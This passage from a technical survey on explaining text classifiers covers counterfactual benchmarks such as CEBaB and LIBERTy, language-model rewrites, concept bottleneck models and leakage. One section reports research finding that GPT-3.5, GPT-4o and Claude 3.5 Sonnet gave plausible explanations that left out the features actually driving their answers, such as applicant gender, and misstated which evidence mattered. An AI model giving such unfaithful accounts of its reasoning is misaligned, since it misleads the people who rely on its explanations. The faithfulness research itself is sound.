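| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues say the effects for BERT and the human raters align well. This is true of food and noise, but BERT's response to service is about 45% stronger than the human raters'. A faithful explanation has to match BERT's figures, even though the human figures would seem more reasonable.

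They then tested six explanation methods, including TCAV, INLP and CausaLM, against a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of better service on a review, the baseline looks for another real review with positive service and the same predicted values for all other features. It then subtracts the classifier's output for the original from its output for this match. Only two methods equalled the baseline on any measure: INLP, the erasure method from the amnesic probing experiments, and S-Learner, a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the feature labels.

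The comparison put TCAV, CausaLM and a third method at a disadvantage because, unlike the baseline, they didn't have access to the feature's original and new values. The version of TCAV tested returns the same numbers whether the food gets better or worse, although these changes have opposite effects, so it can't be right about both. The result therefore shows that such methods don't estimate the effect of a particular edit, but they may still be useful for other purposes.

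### Counterfactuals from language models

By 2023, language models could do the rewriting. Gat and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to change one feature of a review while keeping the confounders fixed. They used the change in the classifier's output as the explanation, and compared this approach with several matching methods, which select a suitable text from an existing collection instead of writing one.

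Because a classifier gives one probability per label, each effect is a vector with one number per label. Three distances compare the estimated vector with the measured one: cosine distance compares only their directions, the second compares only their lengths, and Euclidean distance reflects both. The table gives the average of the three distances over five classifiers, so lower values mean a closer match.

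| Source of the comparison text | Average error on CEBaB |
|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, with examples in the prompt | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on ChatGPT's rewrites | 0.52 |
| Matching on predicted feature values (the CEBaB baseline) | 0.58 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the star rating | 0.66 |
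| Random review with the new feature value | 0.66 |

An encoder is a network that turns a text into a representation. Matching with an encoder means choosing the review whose representation is closest to the original's. Averaging over ten rewrites or matches instead of one lowered the error of every method. Matching also depends heavily on which texts are available. When the collection included the human-written counterfactuals, the encoder trained on ChatGPT's rewrites had an error of only 0.09.

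Matching is attractive mainly because it can be up to 1,000 times faster than having a language model write a new text for every explanation. *CEBaB* also inspired methods that need neither a rewrite nor a match to explain a new text. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) used reviews paired with approximate counterfactuals to train a second model that imitates the classifier's response to an edit. Gat and colleagues object that every classifier would need its own proxy model.

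They also prove that a method that uses only observed texts can fail to be order-faithful when a hidden confounder is present, while explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if the counterfactuals produce the correct output on average. A language model's rewrites aren't guaranteed to meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't show how well they work.

### LIBERTy: a benchmark with known causes

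In CEBaB, the person who edits what a review says about the service also decides what else should change. Toker and colleagues wanted a reference that didn't depend on such decisions, so in LIBERTy they specified how the features influence each other before any text existed. They used a structural causal model, a set of equations that set each feature's value from its causes and random noise.

One of their three datasets consists of invented interviews between a human resources officer and a nurse. The classifier has to predict whether the nurse will experience no violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence. Age has three levels, from 0 (24–32 years old) to 2 (46–55). Length of service also has three, from 0 (4–9 years) to 2 (20–25 years), and follows this equation:

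length of service = round(0.8 × age + noise), limited to values from 0 to 2

To create a counterfactual, the program keeps the noise, changes one feature and recomputes everything that depends on it. For example, a nurse with age 0 and noise of 0.1 has a length of service of round(0.1) = 0. If her age changes to 2, her length of service becomes round(1.7) = 2, so the older version of her has also worked for much longer. Her seniority depends on her age and length of service, so it may rise too.

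GPT-4o then writes the interview from the feature values. The researchers set it to always choose the most probable next token, because random choices would add uncontrolled differences between the two versions. With this setting alone, the same feature values would always produce the same bland text, so the researchers also give GPT-4o a persona, such as three "fun facts" about the nurse, and a template for the structure of the text. The persona and template are the same for both versions of an interview but differ between interviews.

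The other two datasets work the same way. One contains forum posts in which patients describe symptoms of migraine, sinusitis or influenza, with templates based on real Reddit posts. The other contains personal statements from job applicants, whom the classifier rates at one of three levels. The texts average more than 300 words and each causal graph has at least eight variables, so the task is much more complex than in CEBaB, which has short reviews and four features.

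Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and they prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without training them. They tested eight explanation methods:

- Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the text with the new feature value.
- Five matching methods choose the three most similar existing texts that have the new value. They differ in how they measure similarity.
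- LEACE removes the feature from the representations.
- ConceptSHAP uses TCAV vectors and gives each feature credit for its average contribution when it joins every possible combination of the others. It explains only the model as a whole.

The error distance is the same average of three gaps as before. The researchers score order-faithfulness by taking two changes to the same text and checking, for each label, which change raises that label's probability more. The score is the share of these comparisons in which the explanation agrees with the measurement. Each cell below gives the error distance (lower is better), then order-faithfulness (higher is better).

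| Method | All models | DeBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the label | 0.34 / 0.74 | 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.48 / 0.70 |
| Matching, predicted feature probabilities | 0.44 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.78 | 0.52 / 0.68 |
| Matching, predicted feature values | 0.45 / 0.69 | 0.38 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.67 |
| Matching, general sentence embeddings | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.53 / 0.67 |
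| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease posts, fine-tuned models only) | 0.65 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.42 | not tested |

Ordering the changes at random would match the measured order about half the time and score around 0.5. By that standard, Gemini's counterfactuals and LEACE contain almost no information about which change matters more. LEACE ran on only one dataset, but the comparison is similar when restricted to the same posts and models, where Gemini's counterfactuals average 0.47 for order and the best matching method averages 0.79.

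The order-faithfulness of Gemini's counterfactuals varies widely between models and is only 0.10 for Llama on the disease posts. Ties are a more likely cause than a consistently reversed ranking, which would be very accurate if inverted. If two rewrites both leave Llama's output unchanged, the explanation ranks the changes equally, which doesn't match a measured difference in either direction. Without Llama, the average for Gemini's counterfactuals rises from 0.49 to about 0.54, which is still poor.

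The winning method's lead also depends on the model being explained. The method uses a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the label, much like one of the models it explains, and its error for that model is only 0.16. For GPT-4o, its error is 0.48, and its order-faithfulness of 0.70 is barely better than the 0.67 to 0.68 of three other matching methods. On CEBaB, an encoder trained to predict the star rating did no better than a random match. This kind of matching therefore looks most promising when the encoder resembles the classifier, and less certain for a large language model that someone else trained.

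The methods rank similarly for global explanations. Averaged over the datasets, the fine-tuned encoder ordered 84% of feature pairs correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini's counterfactuals and 41% for ConceptSHAP. A method that does well on average can still make an important error. For GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, the three most influential features were work experience, education and race. The best matching method listed education, work experience and age, so an auditor who relied on it would have overlooked race.

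### Why the ranking reversed

Language models' rewrites did much better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to the reference texts. People and language models both change as little as possible when they edit a short review, so a language model scores well on CEBaB by editing like a person. In LIBERTy, a change spreads through the equations before the reference text is written. Results on a benchmark that Gat and colleagues built from tweets fit this explanation. GPT-4 wrote that benchmark's reference texts by editing, and ChatGPT's rewrites again beat every matching method.

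In the nurse interviews, the equation for violence lowers the score by 0.4 before rounding when age rises from 0 to 2. The longer service that comes with greater age lowers it by another 0.4. If the classifier has learned this pattern from the data and Gemini changes only the nurse's stated age, the rewrite leaves out at least half of the total effect.

Telling the language model what else may change did not solve the problem. On the job applications, Toker and colleagues compared four prompts with different instructions about confounders and mediators, and the error distances stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. They chose the prompt that distinguishes confounders from mediators, which they describe as the best. But in their results, a prompt that lists all the features did slightly better, with 0.54 and 0.58 compared with 0.57 and 0.54. The choice may have made the method's results slightly worse,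 but not enough to change its rank.

Part of the gap may come from how LIBERTy produces its references. GPT-4o rewrites the whole text from the new values instead of editing the original, so the wording can drift even when the persona and template stay the same. In one published pair, an applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium, and the new statement adds mentions of better client engagement and opportunities to lead teams. LIBERTy counts the classifier's response to these additions as an effect of socioeconomic status, although no editor could have predicted them and few readers would consider them part of what the feature means.

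Running a classifier on an edited review measures exactly how it responds to that edit. LIBERTy shows that the response to a minimal edit is a poor estimate of the total effect when other features would have changed too. Toker and colleagues go further and argue that comparisons with human edits test how well a model imitates human editing, not whether it estimates causal effects. That claim is too strong, because some causal questions require a minimal edit. For example, someone who wants to know whether a hiring model treats otherwise identical men and women differently needs one, because the total effect would also include differences in education or experience.

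### From facts about people to sarcasm and clickbait

LIBERTy's texts are synthetic, but thirteen annotators rated their fluency at 4.85 out of 5 and found 94% of the specified feature values in them. For job applications the share was only 85%, so some changes the equations made to features may barely show in the text. None of the five explained models is among the leading models of late 2026, and the results for GPT-4o may not carry over to its successors.

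Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o responds little to demographic features, probably because of training meant to reduce bias, but their measurements only partly support this. They measure sensitivity as the sum of the absolute changes in all label probabilities. On the job applications, GPT-4o was the least sensitive of the five models to gender and age. In the nurse interviews, however, its sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of the five and well above the 0.48 that the equations imply. Llama scored between 0.21 and 0.23 for every feature of the interviews, so its low scores for race and gender reflect a general lack of response.

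A bigger limitation for explaining text classifiers is the kind of feature these benchmarks test. Age, education and headaches are facts that a text can state in one sentence, whereas sarcasm and exaggeration lie in how a text is written. None of the benchmarks covers sarcasm or clickbait. The closest features are the adjectives in *CausaLM* and those in the tweets from Gat and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave the writer an age, a gender and a job. One teenage version begins "OMG, like", so the writer's age shows in the style.

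A clickbait version of LIBERTy would need an equation for how often writers who withhold a fact also use "this one" or exaggerate. Such equations would be hard to justify, because these properties overlap in a way that age and education don't. The matching methods might also work less well. Two of them rely on LIBERTy's feature classifiers, which were 90% to 96% accurate. The sarcasm detector WM-SAR averaged only 75%, and every mislabelled text could become a bad match. There is therefore no good reason to assume the methods would rank the same.

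### Do a language model's own reasons match better?

When the classifier is itself a language model, people can simply ask why it chose a label. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, examined whether a model's answers are at least consistent with its stated reasons. Applied to the kitchen headline, their method would work as follows:

1. The language model labels the headline, states a probability, and lists its reasons with weights, such as 0.7 for "withholds the key fact" and 0.3 for "exaggerates".
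2. A program changes the weights slightly, perhaps to 0.6 and 0.35, and asks the model for a new probability given these weights. It repeats this many times.
3. The program fits a weighted sum that predicts the probability from the weights. Its coefficients show how strongly each stated reason moves the stated probability.

Across four language models and three tasks, including film reviews and hateful comments, the fitted sums explained between 16% and 42% of the variation in the probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that many models' decisions are approximately linear in their stated reasons, but the sums left most of the variation unexplained. When they also rewrote the texts to shift the reasons, the fitted sums predicted the models' new probabilities better than a constant did.

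Both tests use weights that the model outputs for its own reasons. A model that reacts only to the words "this one" could list "withholds the key fact" as its main reason, raise its probability whenever someone increases that weight, and score well on both tests. Chen and colleagues state that they test consistency, not causal correctness. They also asked people, including three gastroenterologists for medical cases, whether the reasons pointed in the expected direction. Agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.84, but this measures how plausible the reasons are to people. Other consistency checks also give no general reason to trust such explanations. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the results depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

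*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's stated reasons with measured effects. In its introductory example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills 85% of the time and age 62% of the time, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, GPT-3.5 switched to the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

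To measure a feature's effect, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For the gender swap it is:

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42

They compare these effects with how often the explanations cite each feature as an influence. Suppose changing the applicants' ages had an effect of 0.05 and changing their traits had an effect of 0.03. Both numbers are invented, but the rates of mention are averages over the two versions of the example.

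| Feature | Effect on the choice | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.42 | 0% |
| Age | 0.05 | 67% |
| Traits and skills | 0.03 | 84% |

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two columns, here about −0.99. A perfectly faithful model would score 1. A correlation computed from one question's few features is unreliable, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information from similar questions. The score doesn't reflect which way a feature shifts the answers, because the divergence measures only how much they change. An explanation that cited gender as a reason to favour the man would still count as naming the right influence, even if gender had the opposite effect.

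The researchers applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, they found explanations that left out its influence, and all three models also gave explanations that left out the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the models' explanations included misleading claims about which evidence had affected their answers. We can't use these results to place stated reasons in LIBERTy's ranking, because the studies use different tasks and scores. But they show that a language model can give sensible-sounding reasons that leave out the feature with the largest effect.

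Matton and colleagues use another language model to write the edited questions, an approach that did badly on LIBERTy. That result counts less against them because they want to change one feature and hold the others fixed. Their measurements still depend on the quality of the edits. If a rewrite meant to change an applicant's age also made her sound more experienced, the measured effect of age would include the effect of experience.

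## Can a classifier be made to decide only through named features?

Language models can leave the most influential feature out of their stated reasons because their labels don't have to depend on those reasons. Concept bottleneck models are designed to build in that dependence. One part of the classifier scores a fixed list of linguistic features, and the other computes the label from the scores. The small logistic model of clickbait cues already had this structure, but it could use only features that a program can count. A bottleneck model can also learn to score features that require judgement, such as "withholds the key fact".

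### From text to scores to label

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write the two parts as functions:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g turns a text x into ĉ, a list with one score per feature, and f turns that list into the predicted label ŷ. The scores often range from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and f is often a weighted sum.

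Suppose a bottleneck model scores "Doctors are stunned by this one kitchen habit" on two features. The weights and scores are invented.

| | Weight | Score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −2.0 | | −2.0 |
| Withholds the key fact | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Exaggerates | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **Logit** | | | **−0.45** | | **2.7** |
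| **Probability of clickbait** | | | **0.39** | | **0.94** |

The model passes the headline because g missed the withheld fact. An editor who notices the low score can set it to 1, and f then flags the headline. The correction doesn't change g, so g may give the same wrong score to the next headline that withholds a fact.

Corrections can also add information that the input lacks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs before the model predicts. Similarly, an editor who has read the article could change the score for exaggeration.

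Parisini and colleagues describe three ways to train the two parts, using examples with labels for both the features and the outcome:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the hand-labelled features, and f learns to predict the outcome from the hand labels. The parts are connected only afterwards.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces, including its mistakes.
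- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising λ × (error on the features) + (error on the outcome).

λ sets how much weight training gives to getting the features right. If λ is 0, the model is an ordinary classifier with feature names attached to one of its layers. In joint training, errors in predicting the label also change g, so the feature scores can shift towards whatever reduces those errors.

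### Scoring features without hand labels

Labelling every training text for every feature is expensive, so developers of text bottlenecks have turned to language models. Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 to propose the features and score them, without human labels for the features. A trained layer then combines the scores into a label. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, object that a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. They also object that features in free text have no standard form, so a list may mix targets, such as "targeted group discrimination", with linguistic patterns, such as "irony or sarcasm".

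CB-LLM (ICLR 2025) uses ChatGPT to propose the features and an embedding model to score them. The embedding model converts features and texts into vectors that lie close together when their meanings are compatible. Training then aligns units in the classifier with the resulting similarity scores. This avoids a separate prompt for every combination of text and feature, but a text can score high on a feature it doesn't have. For example, a review that begins "I'm not being sarcastic" may lie close to "sarcasm" because it mentions the subject.

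Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues use adjectives as features. Their Speech Concept Bottleneck Model (SCBM) recognises hate speech and counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate. Social scientists compiled the list, which includes "hostile", "conciliatory" and "sarcastic". SCBM scores a text in three steps:

1. For each adjective, a prompt asks the language model Llama 3.1 whether the adjective describes the text.
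2. A program adds up the probabilities of all the first tokens that mean "yes". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.50 and "yes" has 0.15, the adjective scores 0.65. Repeating the prompt gives the same score, whereas sampled answers could differ.
3. A small network multiplies each score by a relevance value between 0 and 1, which it computes from all the scores together. It then passes the results through a hidden layer to predict the label.

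The table compares SCBM with XLM-RoBERTa-large, an unconstrained multilingual relative of BERT that the researchers trained on the same data. The figures are macro-F1 scores, which average F1 across all labels and give rare labels the same weight as common ones.

| Dataset | Task | SCBM | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval | Offensive German posts | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| ELF22 | Overt or covert trolling | 0.693 | 0.680 |
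| HS-CS | Hate, neutral or counter-speech | 0.581 | 0.572 |
| CONAN | Seven types of reply to hate | 0.630 | 0.746 |
| TSNH | Counter-speech or not | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Average | | 0.685 | 0.713 |

SCBM does slightly better than the unconstrained model on ELF22 and HS-CS, almost matches it on GermEval, and does worse on TSNH and much worse on CONAN. CONAN's labels include "facts", "question" and "humor", and adjectives about tone probably don't help much in identifying whether a reply states a fact or asks a question. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 for the labels directly, it averaged only 0.42, so most of SCBM's performance depends on training the small network.

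That network has about 76,000 trainable parameters, compared with roughly 560 million in XLM-RoBERTa-large. But SCBM also needs an eight-billion-parameter language model, which must process one prompt per adjective for every text. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues call SCBM fully transparent, although they acknowledge that the language model that supplies the scores remains opaque.

### Looser and more elaborate bottlenecks

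A single number per feature may be too narrow for a difficult task. Concept embedding models give each feature two vectors, c⁺ for its presence and c⁻ for its absence. The final part of the model receives a mixture:

score × c⁺ + (1 − score) × c⁻

A user still sees one score, such as 0.9 for "exaggerates", and can set it to 0 to select the absence vector. But the model computes both vectors from the input, so they can also encode the text's topic or style. According to Parisini and colleagues, this extra information is the main source of the design's accuracy.

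*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) also extends the bottleneck, by connecting features to passages. Its model, CLARITY, is designed to select a continuous stretch of text, compute feature scores from it, and predict the label from those scores. For the kitchen headline, it might select "this one kitchen habit", which would show an editor where to look, as a feature score alone doesn't. However, CLARITY learns its features without feature labels, through training that penalises wrong predictions, scattered passages and overlapping features. The learned features have numbers, such as "Concept 12", instead of names.

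Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, collect features from several layers of a network instead of one. At each selected layer, a small module converts every token's representation into feature values. A learned gate multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1, and the module combines the results into one summary of the text. The final part gives each layer a weight that depends on the label being scored. The contribution of a feature at one layer to the logit is then:

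layer weight × feature value × classifier weight

A feature with a value of 1.2, a layer weight of 0.5 and a classifier weight of 2 adds 1.2 to the logit. The original network still passes its full representations from layer to layer, but the label depends only on the feature summaries. The features get their names after training, so the method combines a bottleneck with later discovery of what its units mean.

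### The cost in accuracy

Bailleux and colleagues compare CB-LLM and CLARITY with an unconstrained BERT. All three use the same version of BERT, and the figures are accuracy.

| Dataset | BERT | CB-LLM | CLARITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 91.0% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 78.9% | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 96.2% | 95.0% | 96.2% |

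CB-LLM loses up to 2.4 points, while CLARITY loses almost nothing. But results from different papers aren't comparable. On AG News, Ranjbar and colleagues measured 94.8% for an unconstrained RoBERTa and 94.5% for CB-LLM, which is much higher than CB-LLM's 90.0% here.

Their own method lost much more performance on some tasks than on others. On AG News, it reached 94.4%. For toxic comments, its F1 was 0.708, compared with 0.716 for an unconstrained network. On GoEmotions, a collection of short texts with 28 emotion labels, macro-F1 fell from 0.523 to 0.459, with the largest losses on rare emotions. A bottleneck therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly when there are few labels and each has clear signs, but much more when a model has to make fine distinctions from few examples.

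A small loss in performance is encouraging only if the classifier actually relies on the named features. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, for example, also combined their adjective scores with the representations of a smaller XLM-RoBERTa. The average rose to 0.696, but the classifier no longer had to rely on the adjective scores to choose a label.

### Does the label follow from the scores?

Bailleux and colleagues argue that interpretability built into the architecture ensures that explanations reflect the decision process. This is true of the invented headline model, because its logit depends only on the two scores and anyone can recompute it from them. For other designs, the claim has to be shown to hold, as Jacovi and Goldberg insist for all models that are supposedly interpretable by design.

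CLARITY has an optional connection that takes BERT's representation directly to the final part. When it is on, the label can depend on information that bypasses the features. Selecting a passage may also restrict the classifier less than it appears to, because BERT processes the whole text before CLARITY computes the feature scores. The representations of "this one kitchen habit" therefore already contain information from "doctors" and "stunned". When Bailleux and colleagues gave a small version of CLARITY only the selected passages, its predictions matched those for the full text in 94% of cases on DBpedia but only 83% on CEBaB. They attribute 42% of the mismatches to implicit information outside the passage.

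In Bailleux and colleagues' experiments with individual features, the ten most active features always switched on together, in the same 20 texts. In four of five examples, changing any one of the top features had a negligible effect on the prediction, so a user who corrected one of them would usually make little difference. Bailleux and colleagues conclude that the features may work as a group.

SCBM has no such bypass, but its explanations leave out part of the calculation. They list the adjectives that score highest after the relevance step and before the hidden layer. A high score doesn't show whether the adjective raised or lowered the probability of the predicted label. In the three published examples, "exclusionary" is among the top ten adjectives for a hateful comment, a neutral comment and a counter-speech comment. An explanation that included the hidden layer might show that the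 word mattered in only one of them.

For Gated Concept Adapters, Ranjbar and colleagues tested directly whether the features affect the prediction. On GoEmotions, zeroing the ten features that most supported a label lowered that label's probability by 0.283 on average, while zeroing ten random features lowered it by 0.001. The label clearly depends on the selected features, but the test can't show that those features are meaningful. The gap was even larger, at 0.368, in a version trained without any of the penalties meant to make features distinct and selective.

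Making corrections easier can also weaken the connection between the features and the decision. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that corrections have little effect in image models with many noisy scores and no hand-labelled features. It replaces the final weighted sum with a language model that reads the names of the detected features. A user can then tell the model that a bird's eye is white, or add a feature that was not on the list. On bird photographs, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5%. But nobody can trace how the language model gets from the features to the species, whereas the weighted sum had been the easiest step to check.

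### When a score carries more than its name

Even if f is a simple sum, the scores themselves can contain information that doesn't belong to their features. This is leakage. Suppose a model labels forum comments as abusive or harmless, and its only feature is "sarcastic". In the invented training data, four kinds of comment are equally common, and only sarcastic comments about politics are abusive. The model has no feature for the topic, but joint training can hide the topic in the exact value of the sarcasm score:

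| Comment | Sarcasm score | Logit: −8.5 + 10 × score | Probability of "abusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, about politics | 0.97 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Sarcastic, about sport | 0.73 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Sincere, about politics | 0.27 | −5.8 | 0.003 |
| Sincere, about sport | 0.03 | −8.2 | 0.0003 |

The score detects sarcasm perfectly, since every sarcastic comment is above 0.5 and every sincere one is below. But in this model, 0.73 means "sarcastic and about sport", while a reader would probably take it to mean "fairly sure that this is sarcastic".

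The problem appears when someone corrects a score. A moderator who sees a sarcasm score of 0.73 and knows that the comment is sarcastic might set the score to 1, which only confirms what the model had already got right. But the logit then rises to 1.5 and the probability of abuse to 0.82, so the model now labels a harmless comment as abusive.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If spread isn't one of the features, the model may learn to encode it in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread as well.

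### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They divide it by H, the total uncertainty about the label. For each feature, the "concepts-task leakage" is:

I(score; label)/H(label) − I(true feature; label)/H(label)

Negative results count as zero. In the forum example, knowing whether a comment is sarcastic removes 38% of the uncertainty about whether it is abusive. The exact score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure, "interconcept leakage", compares how much the scores reveal about each other with how much the true features do.

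Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly identical results, then replaced all the feature scores with the true values. The last column shows how far each model's accuracy then fell below that of a final part trained on the true values from the start.

| Data | Model | Feature accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
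|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | Scores between 0 and 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Synthetic table | Unbounded scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| Pictures of 3D shapes | λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Pictures of 3D shapes | λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

Across eight settings with tables or images, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model that responds well to corrections may still leak. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another measure based on information theory, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

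Other tests check whether a feature's score carries information that it shouldn't. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks features by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. Starting with the least relevant features, it checks whether the learned scores predict the label better than the true values do. The paper gives the example of an image model whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

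*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the feature labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the outcome, so a model that still predicts the outcome well must be getting the information some other way (leakage). In the tests, a model without hand-labelled features showed strong leakage because its final part could infer the class from the exact scores. That experiment used images, but CB-LLM also relies on continuous scores without hand labels, so the same test is worth running on it.

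A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model's features explain its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and only 0.002 for an energy-based model called ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label directly from the image, so its feature scores don't have to carry extra information about the label.

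### Reducing leakage or accepting it

The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the two parts independently and round every score to 0 or 1. The sarcastic comments about politics and sport would then both score 1, so f could not tell them apart. Raising λ in joint training also helps, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never fell to zero and very high values made the model worse at predicting the label. They also trace leakage to missing features and a final part too simple for the task. In the forum example, if "about politics" were added to the list, the model would not need to encode the topic in the sarcasm score, as long as f could respond to the combination of politics and sarcasm.

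For text, feature scores from a frozen language model offer partial protection. Training SCBM's small network can't change Llama's scores, so it can't add new information to them. But the network can still use any information the exact probabilities happen to contain. From the combined scores of the more than 100 adjectives on the list, it may be able to identify a topic or a community that no adjective names.

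Rounding has a price. He and colleagues report these results for the same bird photographs, where the task is to identify the species:

| Model | Feature accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores | 96.0% | 70.8% |
| Continuous scores | 96.5% | 75.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 96.2% | 79.9% |
| Unconstrained network | – | 82.5% |

Feature accuracy hardly differs, but species accuracy rises as more information can reach the final part of the classifier. Some of the gain from continuous scores may not be leakage, because a score of 0.55 can also reflect real doubt about a feature, which is lost in rounding.

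Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should accept some leakage, because real lists of features are almost always incomplete. Without leakage, a model can't use relevant information that the list omits. He calls leakage "benign" if it preserves this missing information and stays separate from the part of the representation that a user changes in a correction. To encourage this, he adds a training step that gives the model the true values of all the features and penalises it if it still predicts the wrong label. This teaches the final part of the model to respond properly to corrections.

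Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 named features. A model that used those features alone identified 47.6% of the birds. Adding 500 unnamed units raised this to 73.3%, and the larger model predicted the named features almost equally well and benefited more from corrections. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the model without the unnamed units. He takes this as strong evidence that the two models use the features in similar ways.

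The comparison of weights doesn't show how much the unnamed units matter together. If each of the 500 units adds only 0.01 to a logit, they add 5 in total, even though none would appear among the top five. The 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that their combined influence is large. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that an incomplete list limits the explanations of strict models too. But a strict model's named scores account for its whole decision, even though that decision may be wrong because a feature is missing, while the looser model's named scores account for only part of its decision. When the final part of the looser model is a weighted sum, developers could at least show how much the unnamed units contribute, with a display such as "named features +0.5, everything else +1.9".

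### Do the scores follow from the named properties?

Even a model without leakage can have misleading scores. Suppose all the sarcastic comments in the training data are about politics and all the sincere ones are about sport. The function g could then learn to recognise politics and output exactly 1 or 0. The scores would match every hand label, leakage would be zero, and f would be easy to follow. But g would score a sincere comment about politics as sarcastic, so the explanation would be wrong.

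This question arises in practice with SCBM's adjectives. One of its test comments insults another user's intelligence, in reply to a post with a crude sexual remark. The explanation lists "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues say describe the earlier post rather than the comment. They suggest that this awareness of context could help classify whole conversations. But a moderator who used the explanation to justify a decision about the comment would be attributing someone else's words to its writer. Another comment says only that the writer enjoyed a film about the band Queen despite its inaccuracies, and SCBM's adjectives for it include "exclusionary".

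The scores also depend on how the prompt presents the adjective. Changing Llama's assigned role, for example from linguist to psychologist, made little difference, with an average correlation of at least 0.90 between the scores. Adding a definition of each adjective changed the scores much more, and their correlation with the original scores was 0.63 on GermEval and 0.59 on TSNH. If the original scores had closely followed the defined meanings, adding the definitions should have changed them little. Macro-F1 fell only from 0.781 to 0.778 on GermEval, and from 0.739 to 0.702 on TSNH. Quite different scores can therefore predict almost equally well, so good predictions are weak evidence that a score measures the quality it is named after.

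Developers can test the scores with counterfactual texts. Changing the topic of a sarcastic comment from sport to politics should leave the sarcasm score unchanged, while making the comment sincere should lower it. Developers also need to compare the scores with human labels, but the forum example shows why that isn't enough. A score can pass these tests and still add little to the explanation, as when "insulting" means almost the same thing as the label "offensive".

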